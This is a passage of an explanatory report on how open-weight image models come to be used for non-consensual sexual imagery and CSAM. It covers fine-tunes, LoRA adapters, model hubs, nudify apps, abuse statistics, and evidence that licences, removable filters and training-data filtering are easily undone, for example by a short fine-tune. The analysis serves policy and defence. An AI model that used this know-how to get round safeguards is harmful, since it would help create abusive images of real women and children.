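# How fine-tunes, model-sharing hubs and apps turn open image models to abuse

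## Open image models and the path from weights to abuse

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description into a picture. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and let customers use them through a web page. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run on a home computer and change. These models are called open-weight, after the "weights", the numbers that hold what the program has learned. People use them for art, advertising, animation and design, but some also use them to make sexual pictures of classmates, celebrities and other real people without their consent.

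Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It includes fakes as well as genuine photographs that a former partner leaks. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, regardless of consent. In a release by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), the head of a helpline for people at risk of offending describes several forms of AI-made CSAM: real abuse images that offenders have altered, innocent photographs that they have sexualised, and wholly synthetic scenes. The IWF is a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed. A fake nude of a fifteen-year-old made from a school photograph is NCII and can also be CSAM.

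Several parties usually stand between the developer of an open-weight model and the finished picture. A common claim is that misuse really happens late in that chain, with modified models and consumer apps, and that controls belong there instead of on the original weights.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most current image models are diffusion models. The developer collects a very large number of captioned pictures, mixes random noise into each one, and trains a neural network to work out what the noise was. If x₀ is a picture written as a list of numbers, and ε a list of random numbers of the same length, the noisy version at step t is

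xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0 at the last, where only noise remains. The network takes xₜ, the step number t and the caption c, and returns an estimate of the noise, εθ(xₜ, t, c). Training adjusts the weights, θ, to minimize the average squared error, ‖ε − εθ(xₜ, t, c)‖². To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by the user's prompt. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open-weight family, does this on a compressed version of the picture, which is why it fits on a good home graphics card.

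What the model has learned about faces, skin or fabric is spread over hundreds of millions of numbers in θ. No single number stands for nudity, so nobody can remove it by deleting an entry. But anyone who has the file can train the model further, and the result is called a fine-tune. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants better images of livestock and trains the model on pictures of cows. The same procedure applied to photographs of one woman produces a likeness model, a fine-tune that depicts her in any scene the user describes. Often the fine-tune is only a small add-on file, a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

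Hawkins and colleagues explain that to produce NCII, a model must be able to draw both sexual content and an identifiable person. The base model may have learned to draw sexual content from its training pictures, and a fine-tune can add whichever ability is missing.

With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can refuse a prompt, inspect the picture before the user sees it, suspend an account, or fix a filter for every user overnight. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this, does not learn who runs the model or for what, and cannot recall the copies. It can rely only on what it did before release, mainly its choice of training data and any safeguards in the weights, and decide what to publish next.

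### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1

Sexual fakes predate open image models. People made them in Photoshop, and AI tools for "undressing" photographs spread from 2017 onward. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the early tools required skill or time, and the results often looked wrong. Two releases in 2022 removed most of those limits, and the companies behind them made opposite choices about access.

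OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept the weights private. The model produced roughly photorealistic pictures from short prompts. OpenAI reported that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data and had brought in independent red teams to attack the system and find its faults. It blocked prompts that contained explicit terms or the names of celebrities, and it also checked the finished images. Users had to register with a verified email address and could lose their accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people.

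Stability AI followed in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion 1.0 and published the weights. Its precautions were a licence, a user agreement, a beta test, and a classifier that blocked sexual output. All of these failed, because nobody could enforce the licence on other people's computers and users who had downloaded the system could switch the classifier off. The company had trained the model on LAION-5B, a loosely curated collection of web images that contained a good deal of pornography and some CSAM, and it reported no red-teaming for NCII.

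The first victims were mostly celebrities. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method released in September 2022, teaches a diffusion model to depict a particular person from a handful of photographs. Other tools let users redraw part of an existing picture. Because a few photographs from social media or a school yearbook were now enough, nearly anyone could become a victim. Enthusiasts also released versions further trained on pornography and built simple interfaces for people who did not want to use code. Kamachee and colleagues argue that this surrounding software was the final step toward mass misuse, since Stable Diffusion was not very accessible by itself.

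The two releases make a poor experiment because the companies differed in training data, testing and access all at once, so the different outcomes cannot be attributed to openness alone. DALL-E 2's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only OpenAI could see what its users typed, and within four months anyone intent on abuse had an easier tool. One difference does result from open release alone. OpenAI could fix a faulty filter for every user at once, whereas after August 2022 Stability AI could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

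### From the developer to the user

A developer such as Stability AI, Black Forest Labs (which makes the Flux models) or Alibaba trains a base model and releases the weights. The weights reach the public through model-sharing hubs, where people upload and download models. Hugging Face is a large general hub, and Civitai is popular for image models. Modifiers download the base model, fine-tune it, and upload the result to the same hub, where others download that version and alter it again. This can happen many times without the developer seeing it.

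The steps up to this point take some patience with files and settings. Hosted demos and app wrappers remove that work. A hosted demo is a web page that runs the model for the visitor. An app wrapper is a consumer app or website that charges for access to a model through a simple interface. Nudify apps are wrappers that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image within minutes. Dual-use apps can do the same thing but are sold for ordinary photo editing.

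A seller of such an app depends on app stores, advertising networks and payment processors to find customers and charge them. These firms never handle the weights, but an app can lose its income if they stop serving it. The user comes next in the path, followed by the social media sites and forums where the picture spreads.

A skilled person can skip most of this by downloading a base model, and perhaps an adapter, and running both at home. No app, store or card company is involved, and nobody else can refuse once the download is complete. The developer and the hub are therefore the only parties that both the home user and the app's customer depend on, which helps explain why Kamachee and colleagues call them the critical bottlenecks. Even hubs carry only some of the fine-tunes, because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, private communities also make and share fine-tunes that no survey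 of public sites can count.

### How much abuse there is

Data on children are much better than data on adults because United States law requires companies to report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it, and hotlines search for it. Even so, the most quoted numbers are easy to misread.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) announced in January 2026 that photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse had risen by 26,362% in a year, from 13 found by its analysts in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The percentage is so large because the 2024 count was so small. Two months later, IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counted images and videos together and reported a rise of 14%. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a third rate for the same year, based on the number of reports, each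 of which may contain many files.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos of child sexual abuse | 13 | 3,440 (later 3,443) | +26,362% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 (worked back from the 14%) | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports with realistic AI-made CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |

If the total rose by only 14% while videos went from 13 to more than 3,400, then still images must have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,500. They have since increased again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, against 4,512 for all of 2025. That is nearly three times the 2025 monthly rate, though the half-year figure is still slightly below the full-year total that the IWF's percentages imply for 2024. All of these figures count what analysts found, so they may change with where analysts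 look as well as with what offenders make. The shift to video matters whatever the percentage, because IWF analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, against 43% of the other criminal videos they saw in 2025.

In the United States the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. These are reports and not pictures, and Kamachee and colleagues note that they also take in such things as grooming guides and nudify apps. For 2025 there is a breakdown:

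- more than 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM;
- more than 30,000 of users who uploaded a file and typed prompts in an attempt to generate it;
- more than 145,000 of users who ran a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no prompt in the report;
- more than 12,000 of CSAM in training data, and more than 3,000 of other uses such as chat;
- more than 200,000 with too little information to tell what part AI had played.

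NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives an even larger total of 1.5 million AI-linked reports, more than 1.1 million of which Amazon sent after scanning material for AI training. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for different reasons. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the reports that newspapers had described as a flood of AI-made CSAM were therefore not about AI-made CSAM. Amazon also said it had set its scanner to err on the side of false alarms.

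The counts can also be too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. Nearly all CyberTipline reports come from companies, which can report only what crosses their own services. An image someone makes at home with an open-weight model is counted only if it later appears on one of those services. The CyberTipline therefore measures misuse of hosted systems better than misuse of open-weight ones.

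There are no comparable figures for adults. The figures that Kamachee and colleagues collect date from 2023. One, from the research firm Graphika, is that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew more than 24 million unique visitors in a single month. That figure counts visitors rather than images, and it is three years old in a fast-changing trade. There is much less uncertainty about the victims' sex. Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that 99% of sexual deepfakes show women or girls, and Pandey reports that girls appear in 98% of the IWF's 2026 images where analysts recorded age and gender.

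Children have begun to report such fakes themselves. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports of imagery that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

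### Two claims in one

None of these totals shows which tool made the pictures, or by what route the tool reached the person who used it. That gap matters for the claim that misuse really happens late in the chain, because the claim joins two statements that need different evidence:

(a) Most misuse passes through modified models and apps.

(b) Action on modified models and apps works better than action on the weights.

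The ideal test of statement (a), which is about traffic, would trace a fair sample of abusive images back to the software that produced them. Indirect evidence favours the statement, including the tens of thousands of likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues found on public hubs and the dozens of nudify apps that Kamachee and colleagues mention. The statement is also looser than it seems, because someone who runs a downloaded adapter at home has used a modified model but no app. Evidence about apps alone therefore cannot settle it.

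Statement (b) is about the effects of intervening, and testing it requires comparing what happened after a hub removed models or a payment firm cut off a seller with what happened after a developer filtered its training data.

If nine in ten abusive images come from apps, statement (a) is true. But closing apps achieves little if their owners can reopen them under another name within a week, using the same model. A base model that drew nudity badly might have weakened all the apps at once. If most images instead come from skilled people at home, statement (b) could still hold, because nobody can withdraw weights already on people's disks, while a payment ban would at least reduce the number of apps.

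Kamachee and colleagues come close to accepting (a) without (b). They trace the spread of NCII to fine-tunes, easy interfaces and apps, but they still hold developers responsible for what they release, and they hold the hubs responsible too. The answer to (b) may also depend on whether the model has already been released. The chance to act on Stable Diffusion 1's weights passed in August 2022, but the developer of a model still in training has that chance now.

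## How a small fine-tune specialises an image model

After a developer releases a base model, somebody usually trains it further. In full fine-tuning, they train the network on new captioned pictures, adjusting every weight. The result is θ₀ + Δθ, where θ₀ is the released weights and Δθ is the list of changes, which is as long as θ₀. A fine-tune of a model with twelve billion weights therefore also has twelve billion weights, and anyone who wants fifty specialised versions has to store fifty complete models.

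Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round this problem. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft for language models, which were already very large, and described it in *LoRA* (2021). They calculated that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would fill about 35 terabytes. A hundred LoRA versions would fill 354 gigabytes, because they share one 350-gigabyte base and each adds a 35-megabyte file. Image modellers later adopted the method almost unchanged.

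### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most of a network's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and each layer multiplies its input by one or more of them. Let W be one such matrix, with d rows and k columns. It turns an input list of k numbers into an output list of d numbers. Full fine-tuning may change all d × k entries. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

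A is a short, wide matrix (r rows by k columns) and B is a tall, narrow one (d rows by r columns). Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. The modifier sets the rank, r, and normally keeps it far below d and k. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r avoids most of the readjustment that changing the rank would otherwise require. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base.

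With r = 1, A is a single row, B is a single column, and BA is a multiplication table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in B times the j-th number in A. An adapter of rank r adds together r such tables, so it can respond to only r features of a layer's input and change the output in only r directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model needs few directions, and in GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

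The sizes are easy to work out for a real image model. FLUX.1 [dev], an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, has a width of 3,072, according to *DifFRACT* (2026). Several matrices in each of its attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another and to the prompt, are square, as *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes for a sister model. One square matrix of that width holds

3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 parameters.

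*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls 16 a standard low rank for this kind of model. At rank 16, A and B together hold

(16 × 3,072) + (3,072 × 16) = 98,304 parameters,

which is one ninety-sixth of the original. For any square layer the saving is a factor of d/2r, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter. An adapter that corrected 200 such matrices would hold about 20 million numbers. At two bytes per number that is roughly 40 megabytes, against 24 gigabytes for the twelve billion parameters of the full model.

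### What this means for control

A 40-megabyte adapter takes seconds to send and costs almost nothing to host. Adapters far outnumber complete models on the hubs. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined 232,164 items that users had published on Civitai by January 2025. About 94% were adapters of various kinds, and only 4% were checkpoints, which are complete models that can generate images on their own.

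An adapter cannot draw anything without a base model. It is a correction to the weights W of one particular base, so adding it to a different one makes little sense. Releasing a new base model still gives developers only weak control over existing adapters, because people keep the old base on their disks and can move adapters between closely related models. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, transferred adapters for particular pets and objects from Stable Diffusion XL to a smaller model derived from it, without retraining. On a measure of resemblance to the subject, the smaller model scored 0.352 with no adapter, 0.501 with the transferred one and 0.539 with one trained afresh. Their method relies on similarities between the two models' layers, so a base with a quite different design should still need newly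 trained adapters.

Adapters also add together. A user with two of them can run

W + (α₁/r₁) · B₁A₁ + (α₂/r₂) · B₂A₂

and turn each one up or down. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024) treats this as the normal way to work: each adapter specialises in one element, such as a character, a garment or a style, and the user combines them. The example it gives is virtual try-on, with one adapter for the person and another for the clothes.

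Combining adapters makes things difficult for anyone who checks files one at a time. The usual evidence about an upload is its page on the hub. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models advertised for purposes that the hubs' own rules forbid or restrict, and used a language model to read each one's title, tags, description and sample pictures. A combination has no such page, because the user makes it at home, possibly from two files that each looked harmless. A hub could not test every combination in advance either, because 200,000 adapters make about 20 billion pairs, although many may belong to different base models and not work together. Testing each adapter separately is not enough to predict what a pair will produce. The corrections add up exactly inside one matrix, but the network transforms the result non-linearly between layers and repeats the whole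 calculation at every denoising step, so the joint picture is not a simple blend of the two separate ones.

Combining adapters reduces image quality. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) stacked up to three adapters, each for a different person, and the likenesses worsened sharply as the number of people grew. This is probably harder than combining one person with one theme, because the adapters all have conflicting effects on faces.

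Merging can also hide the parts a model was made from. Since W′ has the same shape as W, a modifier can store the sum and publish it as an ordinary full-size model. Researchers have also found ways to merge several adapters into a single small one. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes one such method, warns that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to its data or to the original adapters, and that people could use it to combine risky capabilities.

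### What the base supplies and what the adapter adds

The best evidence on what a base model and a fine-tune each contribute comes from *DreamBooth*, a method for personalising image models that predates LoRA becoming the usual choice. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), at Google and Boston University, wanted a model to draw one particular dog or backpack in new settings. They fine-tuned all the model's layers on three to five photographs and tied the subject to a rare word that users could put in a prompt. Textual Inversion, a rival method from the same year, left the weights frozen and only added a new word to the model's vocabulary. When 72 people compared the results, they preferred DreamBooth's likeness in 68% of cases and Textual Inversion's in 22%. However, DreamBooth required another full-size model for every new subject.

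The 30 test subjects were objects and pets, not people, but two of the experiments still show how much a fine-tune relies on its base model.

In one experiment, Ruiz and colleagues trained the model on photographs of five subjects, labelling each with the right category name, a wrong one or none. Resemblance to the subject scored 0.744 with the right name, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. A backpack labelled as a can sometimes came out cylindrical. The photographs were too few to teach the model what a backpack is, so it needed the name to connect them with what it had already learned about backpacks. In a second experiment, they gave the model four pictures of a cat, all from the front, and it drew the same cat from behind, above and below. The fur pattern came from the photographs, and the rest from what the base model had already learned about cats.

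A likeness model of a person works in the same way. If the training photographs show a clothed woman, the adapter contains her face, hair and perhaps her build. The base model supplies the rest, including the anatomy, lighting and skin texture. It also supplies nudity if its training data included any, as Stable Diffusion 1's did, so the body in the resulting fake is invented, based on other people's bodies.

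A modified checkpoint can replace the base model and produce sexual content much more readily. Wagner and Cetinic gave one-word prompts, for a woman and for a man, to the ten most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai and to two Stable Diffusion base models. The checkpoints mostly produced nude images of women, while the men often wore professional clothes. The base models had a similar but milder bias. The test was small, and some of the ten checkpoints were made for pornography, but they were also the models users were most likely to have. Someone who adds a likeness adapter to such a checkpoint may get a sexual image without asking for one.

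The division is not strict, because an adapter can add a theme instead of a person, including a sexual theme that the base model draws badly or not at all.

A hub's ban on sexual content therefore does not cover the typical likeness adapter. A reviewer who opens one may find only ordinary portraits, because the sexual part is in a different file. The hub has to decide whether to host any models of real people without their consent. If a developer leaves nudity out of the training data, a likeness adapter does not restore it, so a second fine-tune has to.

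### What a likeness model costs

Hawkins and colleagues report that making a likeness model can take as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. These figures come from makers' descriptions of their models, guidance on Civitai and online tutorials, and the time and memory figures were advertised in one YouTube video. None comes from a controlled test, although people often repeat them as if they had been measured. Nobody has shown that a single run at all three minimums produces a convincing face, and some of the most popular models were reportedly trained on around 200 images.

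The claim is still believable. Ruiz and colleagues reported that a DreamBooth fine-tune took about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, even though the method changes every layer. Their subjects were easier, though, because people notice an error in a face more quickly than one in a backpack.

A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is near the top of the consumer range, and many people who might want a likeness model do not own one. They may not need one, because a person with an ordinary laptop could have a hub do the training. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters of all kinds through its site in 2024. The user would then mainly need to find photographs, and many people have posted 20 pictures of themselves online.

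### Ordinary adapters

Artists and researchers also use adapters because they are cheap. Farhadzadeh and colleagues worked with adapters for painting and origami styles, and with one that speeds up a model by cutting denoising steps. *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024) describes fine-tuning image models to depict Gaúcho heritage, the culture of the horsemen of the South American plains. Many small institutions could not afford a project like that with full fine-tuning, which is expensive and needs powerful graphics processors.

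All these adapters have the same form as a likeness model. Each is a set of thin matrices, and neither its size nor its shape indicates whether it holds an origami style or a classmate's face. A rule against all small fine-tunes would therefore mostly affect people making harmless ones. Any narrower rule requires someone to check what the uploader wrote, the sample images or the adapter's output.

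### Editing models that need only a photograph

Newer models can depict a particular person without any training on that person. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction-based editing as a task in which the user supplies a source image and a written instruction, and the model returns an edited image. The instruction might be to change the background, the pose or the clothes.

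FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs introduced in 2025, is one of these. A text-to-image model learns which pictures x are likely given a caption c. Kontext learns

p(x | y, c)

where y is the photograph that the user supplies and c is now the instruction. The program converts y into the same kind of numerical pieces as the picture it is generating and places the two sets side by side in the network's input, so the network can draw on the face in the photograph as it works. No weight changes. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, point out that this kind of model makes personalisation possible without fine-tuning or LoRA training, and they report three to five seconds for a picture of about a million pixels.

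Adapters still have some value. Ren and colleagues compared per-person adapters with models that work from a reference photograph, testing both on roughly 300 people. The adapters often gave a closer likeness, but less reliably and with some loss of image quality. The reference-photograph models made better pictures but let the face drift. For GPT-Image-2, a closed OpenAI model, similarity to the real person fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a competing product, so their high scores for that product deserve caution. They have less of a stake in how adapters and reference-photograph models compare with each other. Drift matters much more to someone who wants a long series of pictures of one woman than to someone who wants a single fake from a single photograph. According to *KINESYS*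 (2026), both open-weight and proprietary editors can now make convincing changes to existing images.

With an editing model, the user supplies the likeness as a photograph, so there is no likeness file to upload, search for or take down. A hub could not prevent this use even by deleting every likeness model it hosts. It can still act on the editing model itself and on adapters that add sexual themes to it, and a company that runs the model for others can refuse requests. The developer can also add safeguards before release. Black Forest Labs says its safety training for the 12-billion-parameter [dev] version of Kontext included classifier-based filtering and adversarial training to stop the model from producing NCII and CSAM.

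## Safeguards built into the weights

An editing model such as Kontext leaves no likeness file for a hub to find, so much depends on what the developer does before release. A developer can set licence terms, attach a filter, remove sexual images from the training data, train the finished model to suppress them, test whether other people can undo that work, and release the model in stages. Most of these measures work better on a company's own servers than on a user's computer.

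Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, give a simple way to measure the difference. Suppose someone wants a picture that the developer has tried to prevent. Modifying the model takes time t₁, making and checking one picture takes time t₂, and the person needs Q pictures to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The whole attempt takes

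t₁ + t₂ × Q

and the safeguard holds against that person if the total is longer than they could reasonably spend. Users of a closed model normally cannot modify it, so its developer concentrates on making Q very large. The developer of an open-weight model has to raise t₁ too, because otherwise a quick fine-tune brings Q back down. Creţu and colleagues suggest that t₁ should come close to the time needed to train a model from scratch. Existing fine-tuning methods take less than an hour on a rented graphics chip.

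### Licences and attached filters

A licence barely burdens law-abiding users unless it also bans commercial use. It still applies after the download, but the developer cannot see who breaks it. Stability AI put two sections against NCII into the licence for Stable Video Diffusion, an open-weight video model. Kamachee and colleagues still found more hits for that model than for any of the other nine open video models they searched for on three sexual AI forums on Reddit.

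Licences are more useful against a business, which has a name and a web host. Black Forest Labs says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but it gives no figures for how many it sends or how many succeed.

Licence terms can differ a lot within one family of models. The nine-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 klein have a non-commercial licence that requires anyone running them to use filters or check the pictures by hand. The four-billion-parameter versions have Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people make, and Black Forest Labs only encourages filters. The company's information page for the smaller model, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists NCII among the forbidden uses but also says that nothing on the page restricts the licence. The ban therefore seems to add nothing to what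 the law already forbids. Hugging Face showed about 229,000 downloads of that version in a month.

An attached filter is a separate classifier that checks prompts or finished pictures and blocks sexual ones. It also blocks some harmless ones, which ordinary users put up with. As with Stable Diffusion 1, whoever runs the model can remove the filter. Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack its FLUX.2 models, and follow-up tests suggested that standard moderation would stop nearly everything the models' other safeguards had missed. A hosted demo run in good faith can get most of that benefit, but a nudify app's owner has no reason to use a filter that would block the images the app sells.

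### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Data filtering leaves the user nothing to switch off, because the model never learned the removed content. Stability AI tried it with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion 1.0. It trained the new model on part of the same web collection, LAION-5B, after using LAION's automatic filter to remove adult images. It had apparently given up this approach by July 2023, when it released SDXL.

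Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tunes of each generation on Civitai and how many of them were tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", here meaning sexual). Their ratio is sexual fine-tunes to non-sexual ones, so dividing the sexual count by the ratio gives the non-sexual count.

| On Civitai | SD 1.x | SD 2.x (filtered) | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual fine-tunes | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of sexual to other | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
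| Other fine-tunes (worked out) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| Sexual share of all (worked out) | 33% | 17% | 41% |

Kamachee and colleagues present this as a success for filtering, and a fall from 37,075 to 186 is certainly striking. But the harmless fine-tunes nearly vanished as well. From SD 1.x to SD 2.x, sexual fine-tunes fell 199-fold and all the others fell about 81-fold:

199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

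Most of the drop, the factor of 81, comes from developers of all kinds of fine-tunes abandoning the filtered model. The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from a fall in the share of fine-tunes that are sexual. If SD 2.x had kept SD 1.x's ratio of sexual to other fine-tunes, it would have had about 456 sexual fine-tunes alongside its 930 others, instead of 186.

How much credit the filter deserves depends on why people left SD 2.0. Some said on Reddit that they left because it could not make sexual content. Driving such people away is an effect of the filter, even though it is included in the factor of 81. Makers of harmless adapters may then have followed, since an adapter fits one base model and people want to share tools and files with the largest group of users. But other things could also have put people off. Users complained that SD 2.0 was poor at celebrities and artists' styles,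 and Stability AI had changed the image resolution and the part of the model that reads the prompt.

People who left SD 2.0 could keep using SD 1.x, which was only a few months old and still on their disks and on the hubs. The Civitai counts are totals without upload dates, so they do not show how many of the 37,075 sexual fine-tunes appeared after SD 2.0 came out. They are consistent with the filter having moved sexual use back to the older model without reducing it.

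Other figures from the same study give slightly more support to filtering. Searches for three sexual words returned only 128 image hits for SD 2.x, fewer than the model's 186 sexual fine-tunes. SD 1.x had at least 179,345 hits, or nearly five per sexual fine-tune, and SDXL had at least 300,000, or about sixteen. The few people who tried to teach SD 2.x sexual content may not have gotten good results, or hardly anyone may have been using the model by then. An image that matches more than one of the words can also count as more than one hit.

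SDXL's popularity for sexual content is weaker evidence that training data matters than it appears. Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images, but the company's technical report for SDXL did not describe such images, and the belief rests partly on how people used the model. It would be circular to infer the training data from the model's popularity for sexual content and then treat that popularity as proof that training data matters. NSFW tags also do not distinguish fine-tunes that depict a real person from those that depict a drawn character or nobody in particular.

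### Wan 2.x and the market for open video models

Wan 2.x, a family of open-weight video models from Alibaba, is a difficult case for data filtering. Its technical report states in one sentence that the company scored all its training data for NSFW content and filtered it. The report does not explain how strict the filter was or what remained, and Alibaba did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked.

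They compared all ten families of general-purpose open video models that were released since the start of 2024 and downloaded from Hugging Face more than 10,000 times in the month to 8 October 2025. For each family, they counted search results on Reddit, fine-tunes on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai models, and videos on Civitai. Each cell in the table gives the family's share of the sexual results, followed by its share of the rest.

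| Model | Reddit | Fine-tunes | Civitai videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | under 1% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |

Kamachee and colleagues say all four models are used disproportionately for sexual content. Only Wan passes that test on every measure. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each pass on one measure out of three, which could be chance. The searches are also rough, because some of the ten model names, such as Cosmos and Mochi, are ordinary words.

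Wan's general popularity also explains much of its use for sexual videos. On Civitai, it accounts for 94% of sexual videos and 91% of the others. But Wan is overrepresented in sexual content on Reddit, by a factor of about 2.5, and among fine-tunes, by about 1.5. People still choose Wan for sexual content despite whatever Alibaba removed.

These figures could result from an incomplete filter or from a thorough one that modifiers later undid. The counts cover fine-tunes and finished videos, not what the original weights produce, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. The available alternatives may also matter. In late 2022, someone who disliked the filtered Stable Diffusion could return to an earlier version that was nearly as good. If Wan was clearly the best open video model in 2025, modifiers had a reason to do the extra work.

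### What a filter misses

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering as a safeguard against CSAM by training image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Removing known CSAM from the training data is not enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult pornography from separate pictures may be able to combine them. The developer has to remove at least one of the two. The researchers chose to remove images of children, partly because "sexually explicit" is much harder to define than "under 18".

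For NCII of adults, the equivalent would be to remove all images of people from the training data, which hardly any developer would accept. An OpenAI team did this with its GLIDE model, which then could not draw people for any purpose.

A filter can remove only the images its detector finds. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding images of children. The best one found 93.9% of them but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures of adults. At that rate, it would miss millions of images of children in a collection of billions. It was also slow, taking nine days on eight data-centre chips to label 34 million images, and the collections used to train commercial models are far larger.

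Since nobody may lawfully experiment with CSAM, the team used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks, and the model has to combine them with the filtered subject. Human raters then judged the pictures. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and Q is the smallest n that brings this to 95%. The filtered models had a Q of 12 on one dataset and 9 on the other, which means that between a fifth and a third of single attempts succeeded. Filtering did have some effect, as raters were much less confident that they were looking at a child, and they judged the children they did see to be seven or eight years older than those from the unfiltered models.

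A short LoRA fine-tune removed most of that effect. The filtered model then needed one more attempt than the unfiltered one on the first dataset and no more on the second. Filtering also made no significant difference to likeness models, though that test had only three subjects and five raters.

To test whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that could not have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data because it appeared in November 2022, after Stability AI had finished the model. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

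Glasses are a much simpler addition than sexual content, so the results may not transfer exactly. The team also left glasses in the training data, just as a developer who filters only children would leave nudity in. If a developer removed both, someone modifying the model would have to restore both. Commercial developers, however, train on far more images, so the same detector would miss more images of children.

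Filtering also makes the models somewhat worse for ordinary users. Standard quality scores barely changed, but on one of the two datasets the filtered model had more trouble drawing a playground, probably because the filter had removed most pictures of playgrounds along with the children in them. When asked for a mother, filtered models drew older women. On the dataset that contained only pictures with faces, they also produced more painting-like pictures of women and mothers. A filter for nudity would have its own side effects, which this experiment did not measure.

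Kamachee and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can restore whatever a filter removes, yet they call filtering a substantial barrier. The disagreement is mostly about whom the barrier has to stop. It delays an offender who is willing to fine-tune a model by only an hour, but it may well stop a teenager who only types prompts. However, many users get their model from a modifier or through an app, and a modifier needs to fine-tune only once for everybody who downloads the result. Filtering therefore protects people in practice when few modifiers undo it. Few did so with SD 2.x because an unfiltered alternative was readily available, but that alternative also meant that the filtering gave little protection.

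### Unlearning and tamper resistance

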